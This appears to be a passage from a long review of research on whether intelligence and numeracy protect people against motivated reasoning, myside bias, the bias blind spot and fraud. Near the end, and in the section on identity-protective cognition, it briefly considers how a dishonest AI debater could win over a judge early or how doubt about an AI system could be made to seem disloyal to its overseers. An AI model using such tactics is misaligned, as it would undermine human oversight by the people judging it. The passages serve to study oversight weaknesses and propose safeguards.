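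In these experiments, researchers also tell people to judge accuracy, which may put them on their guard. Pennycook and Rand also asked participants whether they would share each headline online. Reflective people were less willing to share the false headlines, but they were also less willing to share most of the true ones. Among Clinton supporters in the first study, the correlation between reflectiveness and willingness to share headlines that favoured Republicans was −0.26 for both true and false headlines.

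A third analysis by Pennycook and Rand, which looked at the 44 political headlines one by one, is more worrying. A separate group had rated how likely each headline was to be true. More reflective people rated implausible headlines as less accurate than others did, and plausible headlines as more accurate. The correlation between a headline's plausibility and the effect of reflection on belief in it was 0.80 among Clinton supporters and 0.82 among Trump supporters. Which party the headline favoured made no detectable difference. Reflective people seem to do well because they make better use of plausibility, which was a good guide to truth in this set of headlines.

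Plausibility would be a poor guide to falsehoods written to be plausible. If the same pattern held for them, reflective people would be more likely than others to believe them. Pennycook and Rand's data can't show whether it would, because most of the plausible headlines were true, and more reflective people were less likely to believe nearly all the false ones. Pennycook and Rand do suggest that reflection may fail on subjects such as climate science, where even the most thoughtful members of the public lack the training to judge what is likely.

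## Numeracy and political polarization

Pennycook and Rand found that reflective participants were harder to fool, even with false headlines that favoured their own party. The best-known experiment on the other side of the argument used a small table of figures, which takes some arithmetic to read correctly. In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2013), Kahan, Dawson and colleagues reported that clever people did the arithmetic when it might help their side's case and skipped it when it might not, as expected if they use their reasoning to defend their side. The result became a standard piece of evidence that intelligence makes political bias worse, but most later attempts to repeat it have not clearly succeeded.

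### The skin-cream table

Some participants read about a made-up trial of a new cream for skin rashes. The text explained that rashes sometimes get better or worse on their own, so the researchers had compared patients who used the cream for two weeks with patients who did not. One version gave these results:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who used the cream | 223 | 75 |
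| Patients who did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Participants then had to choose whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better, or more likely to get worse, than people who didn't.

At first sight the cream looks good. Of the patients who used it, 223 got better and only 75 got worse, but many of them might have recovered anyway. It is also true that 223 is about twice 107, but far more patients used the cream than went without it. The useful comparison is between the shares of each group that improved. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2020), in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, who reused these figures, set out the sum:

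With the cream: 223 ÷ (223 + 75) = 74.8% improved

Without the cream: 107 ÷ (107 + 21) = 83.6% improved

So patients did better without it. About 25% of those who used the cream got worse, compared with 16% of those who didn't.

Kahan and colleagues chose the figures so that both shortcuts would lead to the wrong answer. In another version, they swapped the column headings, so the right answer was that the cream worked. They measured numeracy with nine word problems, including trick problems from the standard test of cognitive reflection, so the score reflects a habit of checking answers as well as skill with numbers.

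The task was hard even for numerate people. In the skin-cream versions, only 48% of those who scored 4 or more out of 9 on the numeracy test chose the right answer. Among the top tenth, who scored at least 7, 75% did.

### The same figures about guns

Two other versions used the same four numbers as counts of cities. Some of the cities had recently banned carrying concealed handguns in public, and the columns showed how many cities with and without a ban saw crime fall or rise in the following year. Swapping the headings again changed which conclusion the figures supported. The polling firm YouGov recruited a varied national sample of 1,111 American adults, each of whom saw one of the four versions. Kahan and colleagues placed participants on a scale from liberal Democrat to conservative Republican, and expected liberals to believe that a ban reduces crime and conservatives to believe the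 opposite.

Politics made no meaningful difference to how people read the skin-cream table, but people read the gun table better when its figures supported their own side. Among less numerate people, who got 3 answers right on the numeracy test, those whose side the table supported were 25 percentage points more likely to read it correctly than political opponents who saw the same table. Among highly numerate people, who got 7 right, the gap was 45 points.

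These are estimates from a statistical model. The next table gives the same model's estimates of how much numeracy helped. Each entry shows how many percentage points more likely a highly numerate person was to answer correctly than a less numerate person with the same politics.

| Participant | Figures support own side | Figures contradict own side |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal Democrat | 32 (±20) | 11 (±20) |
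| Conservative Republican | 21 (±16) | 3 (±16) |

Numeracy helped people a good deal when the right answer suited their politics, and had no clear effect when it didn't. Kahan and colleagues think this is because people are more likely to check a first impression they dislike. In a table like the one above, with "decrease in crime" over the first column, the 223 makes it look as if the ban reduced crime. A Democrat likes that answer and stops there, so she gets it wrong however numerate she is. A Republican dislikes it and looks for a mistake. He finds one and gets the answer right if he is numerate, but otherwise he may look just as hard and find nothing. This also explains why less numerate people did worse than numerate ones even when the right answer suited them. If everyone had simply picked their party's answer without looking at the figures, numeracy would have made no difference.

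The evidence for the wider gap was fairly weak, however. The increase from 25 to 45 points had a margin of error of 16 points either way, so it could have been as small as 4 points. Only about a tenth of the participants, some 110 people, scored 7 or more on the numeracy test, and they were spread across the four versions. The experiment needed repeating before anyone drew broad conclusions from it.

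### Why the bias might serve the person who has it

Kahan and colleagues call their explanation identity-protective cognition. People depend on groups that share their values, and they steer their reasoning away from beliefs that would set them apart from those groups. This kind of motivated reasoning should be uncommon, because few factual questions become signs of group membership. Americans divide by party over climate change and gun control, where a person's answer shows which side they are on, but not over whether antibiotics cure bacterial infections.

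Kahan and colleagues argue that on questions like these, the bias is good for the individual. One voter's opinion about the climate has no noticeable effect on the climate or on government policy, so the voter loses nothing by being wrong. But a voter who disagrees with friends and coworkers may lose their trust and perhaps even a job. So it makes sense for people to believe what their group believes. Clever people have as much reason to do this as anyone else, and they are better at finding evidence for the group's beliefs.

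Kahan and colleagues call such reasoning "expressively rational" because the beliefs express loyalty. They do not think it is good for society, because a country whose citizens all reason this way will be slow to agree on the facts it needs to act on. They do not expect better science teaching to solve the problem, and would rather keep factual questions from becoming tests of loyalty. They accept that some people may have a disposition that counteracts the bias, but think it is rare and distinct from numeracy and cognitive reflection.

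The argument applies only where people suffer little from their own mistakes. A patient who misreads the evidence about her own medicine may be harmed, and an overseer who approves a dangerous AI system may be held responsible for the result. Identity could still distort an overseer's judgment if colleagues saw doubting the system as disloyal. Someone who wanted to mislead clever people could try to make doubt seem disloyal in this way. Kahan and colleagues note that facts can become divisive symbols through strategic calculation as well as by accident.

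### Climate, COVID-19 and the limits of surveys

The theory also drew on surveys from 2011 and 2012, cited by Kahan and colleagues, in which Americans with more education, science literacy or numeracy were more divided along political lines over issues such as climate change and nuclear power. If people disagreed about these issues because they didn't understand the science, those who understood it best should have been the closest to agreement. Kahan also ran an experiment with written evidence instead of numbers and found that people who scored higher on cognitive reflection were more inclined to credit evidence that suited their politics.

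The same pattern appeared early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Researchers followed 1,267 Americans from February to July 2020 and tested their numerical ability and vocabulary. Political divisions over the virus were stronger among those who scored higher, according to PsyPost's *Study finds coronavirus-related polarization is stronger among people higher in cognitive ability*.

But a survey can't show that able people are worse at weighing evidence, because people on different sides don't see the same evidence. An able conservative and an able liberal probably follow the news more closely than their neighbours do, but from different sources. Each may draw sensible conclusions from what they read, and they may still disagree more than a conservative and a liberal who ignore the news.

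Giving everyone the same figures avoids this problem, and the results for COVID-19 were quite different. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022) tested how well 1,114 Americans read tables about masks, vaccines, lockdowns and the drug hydroxychloroquine. Democrats and Republicans did about equally well, whichever conclusion the figures supported. Evidently, the two sides could disagree about the pandemic without misreading data.

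### Attempts to repeat the experiment

Connor and colleagues counted four successful replications by 2020, including one by Kahan and Peters themselves with 1,596 people and an Australian study that asked about climate change instead of guns. They gave little weight to a failed replication by Ballarini and Sloman, who had tested only 55 people, nearly all of them liberal. *Getting the Most Out of Replication Studies*, a post on the site of Kahan's Cultural Cognition Project, also uses that study as an example of how people can misjudge a replication.

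Connor and colleagues' own experiment gave less favourable results. They asked 746 people, most of them British, to read a table about either the skin cream or a stricter entry policy for immigrants that was supposed to reduce radicalization. They say they reproduced the motivated numeracy effect, but they found no evidence for the surprising part of the original result, that highly numerate people were more polarized. This is only weak evidence against Kahan and colleagues, because the money ran out well before the experiment reached its planned 1,600 participants. Participants also researched their topic online before they saw the table, unlike those in the 2013 study.

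The next test, *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (*Cognition*, 2021), was much larger. Persson and four colleagues registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose an analysis afterwards because it gives a favorable result. According to Yu and Opfer's *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* (2024), Persson's team tested 3,000 people and found no general tendency for politics to matter more among more numerate people.

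Kahan and Peters responded to such failures by arguing that the effect would show up reliably only in a large, representative sample of Americans, and that many replications had used small groups of people who were easy to recruit. To meet this objection, Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand recruited 2,355 people for *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning in a large US probability sample* (2023). The participants came from AmeriSpeak, a panel based on random sampling of the American population, which one of the original authors had confirmed was representative enough. Each participant took a nine-item numeracy test and read a table with the numbers from the original study about one of five subjects: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or higher taxes.

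People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the tables correctly when the correct answer suited their political side. Numerate people were more accurate, but their advantage was almost the same whether the answer was welcome or not, with coefficients of 0.111 and 0.110. On gun control, the original subject, politics affected less numerate people more. Those below the median in numeracy were 19 points more accurate when the result was welcome, while those above it were only 2 points more accurate, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

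This is the best single test so far, and it is strong evidence against the idea that numeracy widens the gap. The results for individual subjects are much less certain, because only about 470 people saw each of the five, fewer than saw the gun tables in 2013. The reversed pattern on guns and the hint of the original effect that Stagnaro and colleagues found on taxes could both be due to chance.

More recent experiments also failed to reproduce the original effect, though numerate people still did worse on a political question than on a neutral one. In *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) asked 974 British adults either about the skin cream or about whether allowing more Muslim prayer rooms in German towns raised or lowered support for extremism. Highly numerate people answered correctly 88.5% of the time on the skin cream but only 68.3% of the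 time on prayer rooms, while less numerate people scored 40.8% and 47.0%. Numerate people thus lost much of their advantage on the political question, but there was no sign that they lost more of it when the figures went against their ideology. The test for this was weak because it excluded everyone with moderate views, leaving only 323 people.

### Two readers with different priors

Even if the original effect is real, it might not be bias. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Rethinking the link between cognitive sophistication and politically motivated reasoning*, object that these experiments do not separate people's political identity from what they already believe about the facts. A conservative may think that gun bans raise crime because other conservatives think so, or because of what he has read about them. If able people have read more, or rely more on what they know, they will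 differ more from their opponents even when they are not defending an identity.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, shows how this can happen. A person starts with a prior, the probability that they give to a claim before seeing the new evidence, and the rule says:

new odds = old odds × how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false

Suppose two numerate readers see a study in which crime rose more often in cities that banned concealed handguns. One knows the research that favours bans and starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that bans raise crime. The other knows the research against bans and puts the chance at 90%. Both agree that the study's result is three times as likely if bans raise crime as if they don't. The study therefore raises the first reader's estimate to 25% (odds of 1 to 9 become 3 to 9) and the second's to 96%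 (9 to 1 becomes 27 to 1). Both respond to the study in the same way, by tripling their odds, but they still disagree about what bans do.

Now add two less numerate readers who have never thought much about the subject. The figures are invented.

| Reader | Sure that bans raise crime, before | After the study |
|---|---|---|
| Numerate, favours bans | 10% | 25% |
| Numerate, opposes bans | 90% | 96% |
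| Less numerate, favours bans | 40% | 67% |
| Less numerate, opposes bans | 60% | 82% |

If a researcher asked these people whether bans raise crime, the numerate pair would be 71 points apart and the less numerate pair 15. Numeracy would seem to have made people more biased, even though all four followed the rule perfectly. The assumption that one study should change people's beliefs only modestly is also reasonable, because if a policy had no effect, chance would still produce a gap as wide as the one in Kahan's table about one time in twenty.

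Prior beliefs could have affected participants' answers even though Kahan and colleagues asked only what the study showed, which participants could work out by comparing 75% with 84%. Some may have answered a different question, what gun bans do. But prior beliefs can also affect a careful reader who answers the right question, because they affect when checking seems worthwhile. Suppose a reader expects nine out of ten studies to find that bans reduce crime, and knows that her first glance at a table is right 70% of the time. If her glance suggests that the ban reduced crime, it is about 95% likely to be right, so she has little reason to do the calculation. If it suggests that the ban raised crime, it is only about 21% likely to be right, so she should check. She will therefore check mainly when the result goes against her beliefs, as the partisans in the original experiment did, even though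 she has no interest in agreeing with her friends.

One result in the original paper fits this account well. A person of average politics and numeracy was 26 percentage points more likely to read the gun table correctly when it showed that the ban increased crime than when it showed that the ban reduced crime. Kahan and colleagues had not predicted this, and suggested that many people of differing political outlooks expected a ban to be ineffective. That would be an effect of prior belief, and it was about as large as the party gap among less numerate participants.

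Yu and Opfer tested the two explanations against each other by asking 1,000 American adults what they expected before showing them the data. They found no reliable motivated numeracy when they grouped people by politics. But when they grouped people by expectation, numeracy helped much more with results that confirmed the expectation than with results that contradicted it. This was true even for the skin cream, a politically neutral topic.

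This result is uncertain because Yu and Opfer had not planned the analysis in advance, and about half of all answers were right, no better than guessing. More numerate people also did worse than others when the correct answer was that the cream reduced rashes, which neither theory predicts. Stagnaro and colleagues tested for the same effect of prior beliefs in their better sample. People were 6 points more accurate when the right answer matched what they already believed, but numeracy did not affect the size of this advantage.

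### How much of the claim survives

The results from Stagnaro and colleagues offer some support for identity-protective cognition. After the researchers controlled for prior beliefs, people were still 8 points more accurate with results that suited their politics, so prior beliefs do not seem to explain the whole gap. The adjustment might even understate the role of identity, because if people adopted their factual beliefs out of loyalty to a group, controlling for those beliefs removes part of the effect the theory describes.

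But this defence makes the theory hard to test with such experiments. Researchers can randomly assign tables to people but not political identities, which come with years of reading and conversation. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argue in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2021) that standard experimental designs often cannot show that political motives caused the reasoning. The 8 points could reflect loyalty or relevant beliefs that a short questionnaire missed.

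The difference between loyalty and prior belief matters less for manipulation than it seems. A pharmacist who doubts a miracle cure because of what she knows about chemistry is using her prior beliefs well. But if a manipulator has planted a belief, a victim who checks only surprising results will miss errors in results that support it, whether loyalty or confidence keeps them from checking.

The experiment became famous for the claim that people who are better with numbers are more politically biased in reading them. That claim has largely failed. In the best test, numerate people were more accurate than others even when the figures went against their own side. But politics often affects how people read data, and numeracy did not reliably reduce its influence. In signal detection terms, numeracy improved discernment but left people's bias towards welcome conclusions roughly unchanged, so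 numerate partisans make fewer mistakes than less numerate ones, but their mistakes still favour their own side.

Making the figures easier to read may reduce this bias more than ability does. In the experiment on prayer rooms, Gustafsson and colleagues showed people the table a second time with an explanation of how to do the sum, and the bias shrank only slightly. In a second experiment, with 1,004 people, they printed the percentages in the table, and the bias fell substantially. Yu and Opfer had less success when they drew the figures as lines divided into coloured parts. Accuracy rose from 43% to 56%, but people improved no more on guns than on skin cream. If printed percentages do reduce the bias, it is probably because they make it almost effortless to check an answer that already looks right. An overseer of an advanced AI system will rarely have that help, because nobody has yet found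 an easy way to check the answers that most need checking.

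## Myside bias and the bias blind spot

Numerate people read tables of figures more accurately than others did, but politics swayed both groups about as much. In the 1980s, psychologists who study everyday argument began finding a similar pattern when people dealt with opinions and reasons instead of figures.

### Listing reasons

David Perkins asked people to write down arguments about a disputed issue, then counted how many supported their own position and how many opposed it. *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (Stanovich, West and Toplak, 2013), a review of this research, reports that more intelligent people listed more arguments overall, but most of the extra ones supported what they already thought. Intelligence had much less to do with how many arguments they listed against their own position.

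In a later study, Maggie Toplak and Keith Stanovich asked students to write arguments for and against their positions on several controversies, including whether students should pay the full cost of their education. Students wrote more arguments for their own side, but the size of the imbalance was not correlated with their cognitive ability. Perkins's result suggests it would be larger among abler students. Together, the two studies suggest that intelligent people are no more even-handed than others, but not that they are more one-sided.

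Counting reasons is a crude measure of bias, though. Someone may support higher fees because she knows more reasons for them than against them, and her uneven list would then accurately reflect what she knows.

### Rating other people's reasons

Researchers can avoid this problem by supplying the arguments. Stanovich and Richard West showed students short arguments about abortion, presented as the thoughts of other students, and asked them to grade the reasoning. Experts had judged the arguments roughly equal in quality. Students gave better grades to arguments for their own view, and students with higher ability did so just as much. They also preferred arguments that gave only one side to arguments that gave both, regardless of ability.

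Paul Klaczynski and colleagues had people criticise made-up experiments with flawed designs and either welcome or unwelcome conclusions. People with higher verbal ability wrote better criticisms of both kinds. But everyone was harsher on the unwelcome experiments, and the difference was no smaller among the more able. So an able person will probably find more flaws in a study she likes than a less able person would, but still miss some she would have caught if she had disliked the result.

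A third design compares groups whose circumstances give them a reason to disagree. Smokers, for example, are less likely than non-smokers to accept that second-hand smoke is harmful, and in the 2000s people who had voted for George W. Bush were more likely than John Kerry's voters to think that invading Iraq had made Americans safer. In two experiments with 1,484 university students, Stanovich and West found that ability had very little effect on such gaps. In the wider set of results described in the 2013 review, students showed myside bias on 15 issues, and the bias was no smaller among the more able half on any of them.

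These gaps may not all be bias, because smokers and non-smokers, like political opponents, may have read different things. *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (Stanovich and West, 2008) reports a better-controlled experiment, which gave everyone the same facts and changed only the countries. One group of Americans read that a certain German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the occupants of another car in a crash, and that the United States was considering a ban. Another group read the same statistic about the Ford Explorer, for which it was true, and read that Germany was considering a ban.

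| | German car in the US | American car in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Would ban its sale | 78.4% | 51.4% |
| Would keep it off the streets | 73.7% | 39.2% |

Some of the difference could have a reason other than bias, such as reluctance to tell another country what to ban. But the difference was just as large among participants above the median in cognitive ability as among those below it. Each person saw only one version, so nobody could notice the inconsistency and correct for it. That makes the experiment more like ordinary life, where people rarely meet the same argument with the sides reversed.

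Nearly all these participants were university students, who vary less in ability than the general population, and a narrow range makes any correlation look weaker. This probably does not explain the result. If ability and myside bias had a correlation of −0.20 in the whole population, and students' scores were spread 70% as widely as everyone's, the correlation among students would still be about −0.14, but several of the observed correlations were zero. The finding may not extend to people whose ability is far above the range the researchers tested.

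People varied a good deal in how much myside bias they showed, but ability doesn't seem to predict it. In the study of abortion arguments, the strength and content of a person's opinion did. The Wright Initiative's *Myside bias example* quotes Toplak and Stanovich's suggestion that beliefs differ in how strongly they repel contrary ideas, more than people differ in how biased they are. Students who had spent longer at university showed less myside bias, though this could be because they were older or because others had dropped out. Someone's existing opinion on a subject may be a better guide than their intelligence to whether they will judge an argument about it fairly.

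### Biases that shrink with ability

Intelligence does protect people from some biases. In logic puzzles, people tend to accept an invalid argument if its conclusion is believable and reject a valid one if its conclusion is not. Psychologists call this belief bias. A typical puzzle has the premises "All things that are smoked are good for the health" and "Cigarettes are smoked". More intelligent people are better at seeing that "Cigarettes are good for the health" follows logically from these premises, even though the first is absurd.

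Higher cognitive ability also goes with better use of evidence. *Who uses base rates and P(D/~H)?* (Stanovich and West, 1998) reports two experiments on probability with over 900 participants. To judge whether a symptom points to a disease, people need to know how often healthy people have it too, but many never ask. Participants who saw that this kind of information mattered scored higher on cognitive ability. They also relied more on the data and less on their prior beliefs when judging whether two things were related.

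Stanovich, West and Toplak attribute the contrast to the instructions. The logic puzzles tell people to assume that the premises are true and to consider only whether the conclusion follows. The abortion task did not tell people to set their beliefs aside. Doing so takes mental effort, and on this account more intelligent people can sustain more of that effort when they realize they need to, but they are no better at noticing when they need to.

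This is encouraging for anyone who trains judges, because a warning is easy to give. But the evidence is indirect. A logic puzzle differs from an essay on abortion in many ways besides its instructions. For example, it has a right answer, and people care less about it. The best test would be to give two groups the same arguments, warn only one of them, and see whether ability reduced bias in the warned group.

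It is also less clear than it once seemed which biases are unrelated to cognitive ability. Stanovich and West's 2008 list of such biases included anchoring, in which an arbitrary number influences a later estimate, and outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. The British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss* describes both as quite independent of intelligence when each participant sees only one version of the problem. In a later experiment with that design, David Mandel and colleagues found that people with higher cognitive ability were less prone to both.

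### The bias blind spot

People generally say that they are less biased than others, a pattern that Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross named the bias blind spot in 2002. To measure it, researchers describe a bias and ask people to rate how likely they are to show it and how likely the average person is. The blind spot is the second rating minus the first, so someone who gives herself 3 out of 7 and the average person 5 has a blind spot of 2.

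West, Russell Meserve and Stanovich asked in 2012 whether clever people are less prone to the bias blind spot. In their first study, 482 undergraduates rated how prone they and the average student at their university were to several classic biases, such as ignoring how common something is when judging how likely it is. They also attempted problems designed to reveal those biases. West and colleagues measured what they called cognitive sophistication in four ways: cognitive reflection, need for cognition, actively open-minded thinking and self-reported scores on the SAT, the American university entrance test. Students who scored higher on any of these had slightly larger blind spots, with correlations between about 0.10 and 0.26. In a second, smaller study, the correlation with cognitive reflection was again about 0.10, which could have been due to chance in a sample of that size.

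Popular accounts turned this into a claim that clever people are more biased. In *Why Smart People Are Stupid*, published in The New Yorker, Jonah Lehrer wrote that smarter people were in many cases more vulnerable to thinking errors, and noted that the correlation held for many of the individual biases. But ability correlated with the blind spot for each bias, which is how much less prone to it people *thought* they were than others. West and colleagues found very little relation between ability and the biases themselves. Where bias did differ detectably with SAT scores, including on one question about outcome bias and one about myside bias, higher scorers were slightly less biased.

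The larger blind spot of more able people may not be a mistake. People can't all be less biased than average, but any one person who believes they are may be right. Able people do better on many tests of reasoning, so they have some reason to expect to do better on tests of bias. West and colleagues thought that their able students had reasoned in roughly this way, but that the study happened to cover biases against which ability gives little protection.

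### Are people with larger blind spots less biased?

Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022), in *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, tested this in two experiments with 1,057 Americans and Canadians. They gave participants a short ability test instead of relying on remembered SAT scores, which people may misreport. Ability correlated weakly with the blind spot, at 0.20 in both experiments. With a correlation of that size, about 56 of every 100 people in the top half for ability would also be in the top half for blind spot size, compared with 50 by chance. Actively open-minded thinking had similar correlations with the blind spot, of 0.16 and 0.19. Even people who said that one should look for evidence against one's own beliefs tended to see others as more biased than themselves.

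The second experiment also measured six biases directly, with two versions of each problem. In the anchoring problem, some people had to say whether the tallest redwood was more than 85 feet tall, and others whether it was more than 1,000 feet. Their average estimates of its height were then 190 and 845 feet. In the outcome problem, a doctor went ahead with a heart operation. In one version, the operation had an 8% death rate and the patient lived. In the other, it had a 2% death rate and a larger benefit, but the patient died. People thought better of the first doctor, although the first operation was the worse gamble.

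The other four biases were belief bias, the conjunction fallacy (rating two things together as more likely than one of them alone), the halo effect (inferring other good qualities from one), and self-serving bias (taking credit for success but not blame for failure).

| Bias | Smaller among abler people? | Smaller among people with a larger blind spot for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Yes | No clear link |
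| Outcome bias | Yes | No clear link |
| Belief bias | Yes | No clear link |
| Conjunction fallacy | No clear link | No clear link |
| Halo effect | No clear link | Yes |
| Self-serving bias | No clear link | No clear link |

Mandel and colleagues therefore rejected the idea that people with larger blind spots are right to think they are less biased than others. The one exception, the halo effect, could easily be due to chance, since six such tests have about a one in four chance of producing at least one false positive. People with higher cognitive ability were less prone to three of the biases, but this did not explain why they claimed to be less biased.

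The test could have missed a modest amount of self-knowledge, however, because it measured each person's bias imprecisely. Each person answered only one version of each problem, so the researchers had to estimate a person's bias by comparing that answer with the average for the other version. Someone who saw the 85-foot question and guessed 150 feet may have been strongly anchored, or may just have thought that redwoods were about that tall.

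The correlation also had a different source in each experiment. In the first, more able people saw less bias in themselves than less able people saw in themselves, but both groups rated the average person about the same. In the second, more able people rated the average person as more biased, but the two groups' self-ratings were about the same, which makes it hard to say that intelligence produces complacency.

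Mandel and colleagues prefer a more mundane explanation of the blind spot. The questionnaire tells participants that psychologists have found a certain bias in people, then asks how much the average person shows it, so a high rating just repeats what they have been told. They have no comparable information about themselves, so their self-ratings should vary more and be lower on average, and both were true. In the first experiment, 74% rated the average respondent above the midpoint of the scale, but only 50% rated themselves above it. Pronin and colleagues found in 2002 that people rated their own parents as no more biased than themselves on nearly every question, which also suggests that the blind spot comes partly from asking about the "average person".

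Other replications support the blind spot itself more than its link with ability. A 2021 project led by Subramanya Chandrashekar reproduced Pronin's main effects in preregistered experiments. In *Bias Blind Spot* (2015), Scopelliti, Morewedge and colleagues built a questionnaire of 14 biases and found no correlation with verbal SAT scores and a small negative one with maths scores. Mandel's first experiment used the same 14 descriptions with a proper ability test and found the positive correlation again. The choice of biases therefore can't explain the disagreement, but the 2015 study's use of self-reported scores might.

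Intelligent people are at most slightly more confident of their own fairness, and part of that confidence may be deserved. They are no better than others at recognizing that they need a second opinion. If an overseer's verdict is checked only when the overseer doubts their own objectivity, there is no reason to expect more intelligent overseers to be checked more often.

### Professional philosophers

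Skill in argument might protect people from manipulation even though general intelligence does not. Philosophers spend years learning to separate a claim from its presentation, and Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested whether this training protects them from influences they would themselves call irrelevant.

In a 2012 study, more than 300 people with graduate degrees in philosophy judged pairs of moral cases, as did larger groups of other academics and of non-academics. In one case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can switch it to a track where it will kill one. In another, the only way to save the five is to push someone into the trolley's path. People who read about the push first tend to judge the switch more harshly, and so to treat the two cases alike. The order affected philosophers about as much as the other two groups.

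After the cases, Schwitzgebel and Cushman also asked philosophers about general principles, such as the doctrine of double effect, which says it can be permissible to cause a death as a side effect of doing good, but not as a means to it. The philosophers' answers depended substantially on the order in which they had read the cases. They had all read the same cases by then, so neither group had better information. They seem to have adjusted the principle to justify verdicts that the order had influenced.

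Defenders of philosophical expertise replied that the test was unfair. Regina Rini pointed out in 2015 that philosophers already know these cases and principles well. A philosopher may therefore be recalling a position or reporting a long-standing hesitation, while a layperson is thinking the case through for the first time. Rini concluded that a fair test would need unfamiliar material.

In their second study, also from 2015, Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested another objection, that philosophers would do better if they had time to think. They used trolley cases and a version of Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's problem about a disease that threatens 600 people. One programme will save 200 of them for certain, while another has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most people choose the certain option when they read that "200 people will be saved",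 but gamble when they read that "400 people will die", although the outcomes are identical. Both the wording and the order of the cases substantially affected philosophers' judgments, and no less than they affected those of other academics. Making philosophers wait and encouraging them to consider other ways of describing the case did not reduce these effects, and neither did familiarity with the problems or specialist expertise in them.

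Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann later tested ethicists on five biases and got a slightly better result. Some biases affected the ethicists too, but on others they had a small advantage over laypeople. Expertise in argument may therefore give some protection, though much less than one might hope for in professional philosophers. None of these experiments tested whether philosophers are better at spotting fallacies in an opponent's case, which is closer to what they are trained to do.

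### Arguing and judging

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's 2011 argumentative theory of reasoning may explain why cognitive ability does so little to reduce myside bias. They propose that reasoning evolved mainly for conversation, where people try to convince others and decide whether to be convinced. Someone making a case has little use for objections to it. She can give the first decent reason she thinks of and let her listeners object, which is less work than anticipating everything they might say. Listeners have more cause to be careful, because they lose out if they accept a bad argument. The theory therefore predicts that people will be lazy and biased when they produce arguments, and more demanding when they evaluate someone else's.

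Emmanuel Trouche, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and Mercier tested this in 2016. Participants solved reasoning problems and gave an argument for each answer. They then evaluated arguments that supposedly came from other people, one of which was secretly their own. Of those who did not notice, 56% in one experiment and 58% in another rejected the argument they had given a few minutes earlier. They were more likely to reject it if their original answer was wrong, so they were not just rejecting arguments indiscriminately. Their intelligence had not changed, but they checked an argument better when they thought it was someone else's.

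Group discussion has a similar benefit. In one logic problem, people see four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. They must say which cards to turn over to test the rule that every vowel has an even number on its back. Most people choose the vowel and the even number, but the right choice is the vowel and the odd number, since only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. David Moshman and Molly Geil found in 1998 that about one student in ten solved the problem alone, while around three-quarters of small groups did.

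Both experiments used problems with answers that a person can verify once somebody explains them. Groups do less well when the best argument is hard to recognize even after someone makes it. The evolutionary part of the theory is also much harder to test than the part about behaviour. For example, people who ignore objections are often poor persuaders, so it isn't obvious that natural selection would favour them. But the finding that people examine other people's arguments more strictly than their own holds however that tendency arose.

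This is mostly good news for someone who judges another party's case. The judge did not write the arguments and need not defend them, so she uses whatever ability she has to check them. In an AI debate, the two systems find reasons for their own sides, and the judge checks those reasons, which people do better than finding them.

This advantage depends on the judge not having taken a side. The students who graded arguments about abortion were also evaluating other people's reasoning, but they were biased because they already had an opinion. Once a judge has reached a view, she will probably scrutinize an argument for it as lightly as she would her own, however intelligent she is. A dishonest debater could therefore try to win her over early, perhaps by asking what she thinks so far or by leading her to work out the false conclusion for herself. As a precaution, judges could hear both sides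 before recording even a provisional opinion. The reasons for a verdict could also be given to a second person who has not seen the debate and doesn't know whose reasons they are.

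## Cognitive ability and fraud

Fraud is a more realistic test than the headline and essay experiments of whether cognitive ability protects people from manipulation. In those experiments, nobody adapted the message to the participants or hurried them, and participants lost nothing if they judged badly. Evidence from fraud is harder to interpret, though, because a person's chance of losing money depends on much more than judgment.

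### Four steps to a loss

Four things have to happen before someone loses money. A fraudster has to target them, they have to engage (by answering the call, say, or going to the seminar), they have to miss the deception, and they have to pay or hand over whatever the fraudster wants. The chance of a loss is the product of four probabilities, each of which applies only to people who have got through the earlier steps:

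P(loss) = P(targeted) × P(engages) × P(misses the deception) × P(pays)

Higher cognitive ability should help people notice deception. But people with higher ability also tend to have more education, income and savings, and their savings make them more attractive targets for investment fraud.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a sham investment firm contacts 10% of clerks and 20% of surgeons, and that a fifth of those contacted in each group listen. Half of the clerks who listen believe the firm, compared with 30% of the surgeons. Half of the clerks who believe it have money to invest, compared with three-quarters of the surgeons. The firm then takes money from 5 in every 1,000 clerks and 9 in every 1,000 surgeons, although the surgeons are better at spotting the fraud.

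Research on age shows that a person's risk of fraud can depend heavily on whether fraudsters target them. Kieffer and Mottola (2018) estimate that about one in ten investors will fall victim to investment fraud during their lives. Fraudsters target older people more often than younger ones, but after accounting for this, Kieffer and Mottola found that older people were no more likely to become victims.

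The formula is a simplification. Some people suspect a fraud but pay anyway because they are too frightened or embarrassed to refuse, and intelligence may not help them much.

### Different frauds, different victims

A review by the Stanford Center on Longevity describes studies that surveyed confirmed fraud victims, using lists from law enforcement agencies, and compared their answers with those of people who were not known victims. Victims of investment fraud were very different from victims of lottery fraud, in which people pay a fee to collect a prize that doesn't exist.

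| | More common among investment-fraud victims | More common among lottery-fraud victims |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | Male | Female |
| Household | Married | Widowed, living alone |
| Income | At least $35,000 a year | Under $30,000 a year |
| Education | College degree or more | Less education |
| Financial literacy | Higher | Lower |
| Outlook | Open to persuasive appeals | "Live for today" |

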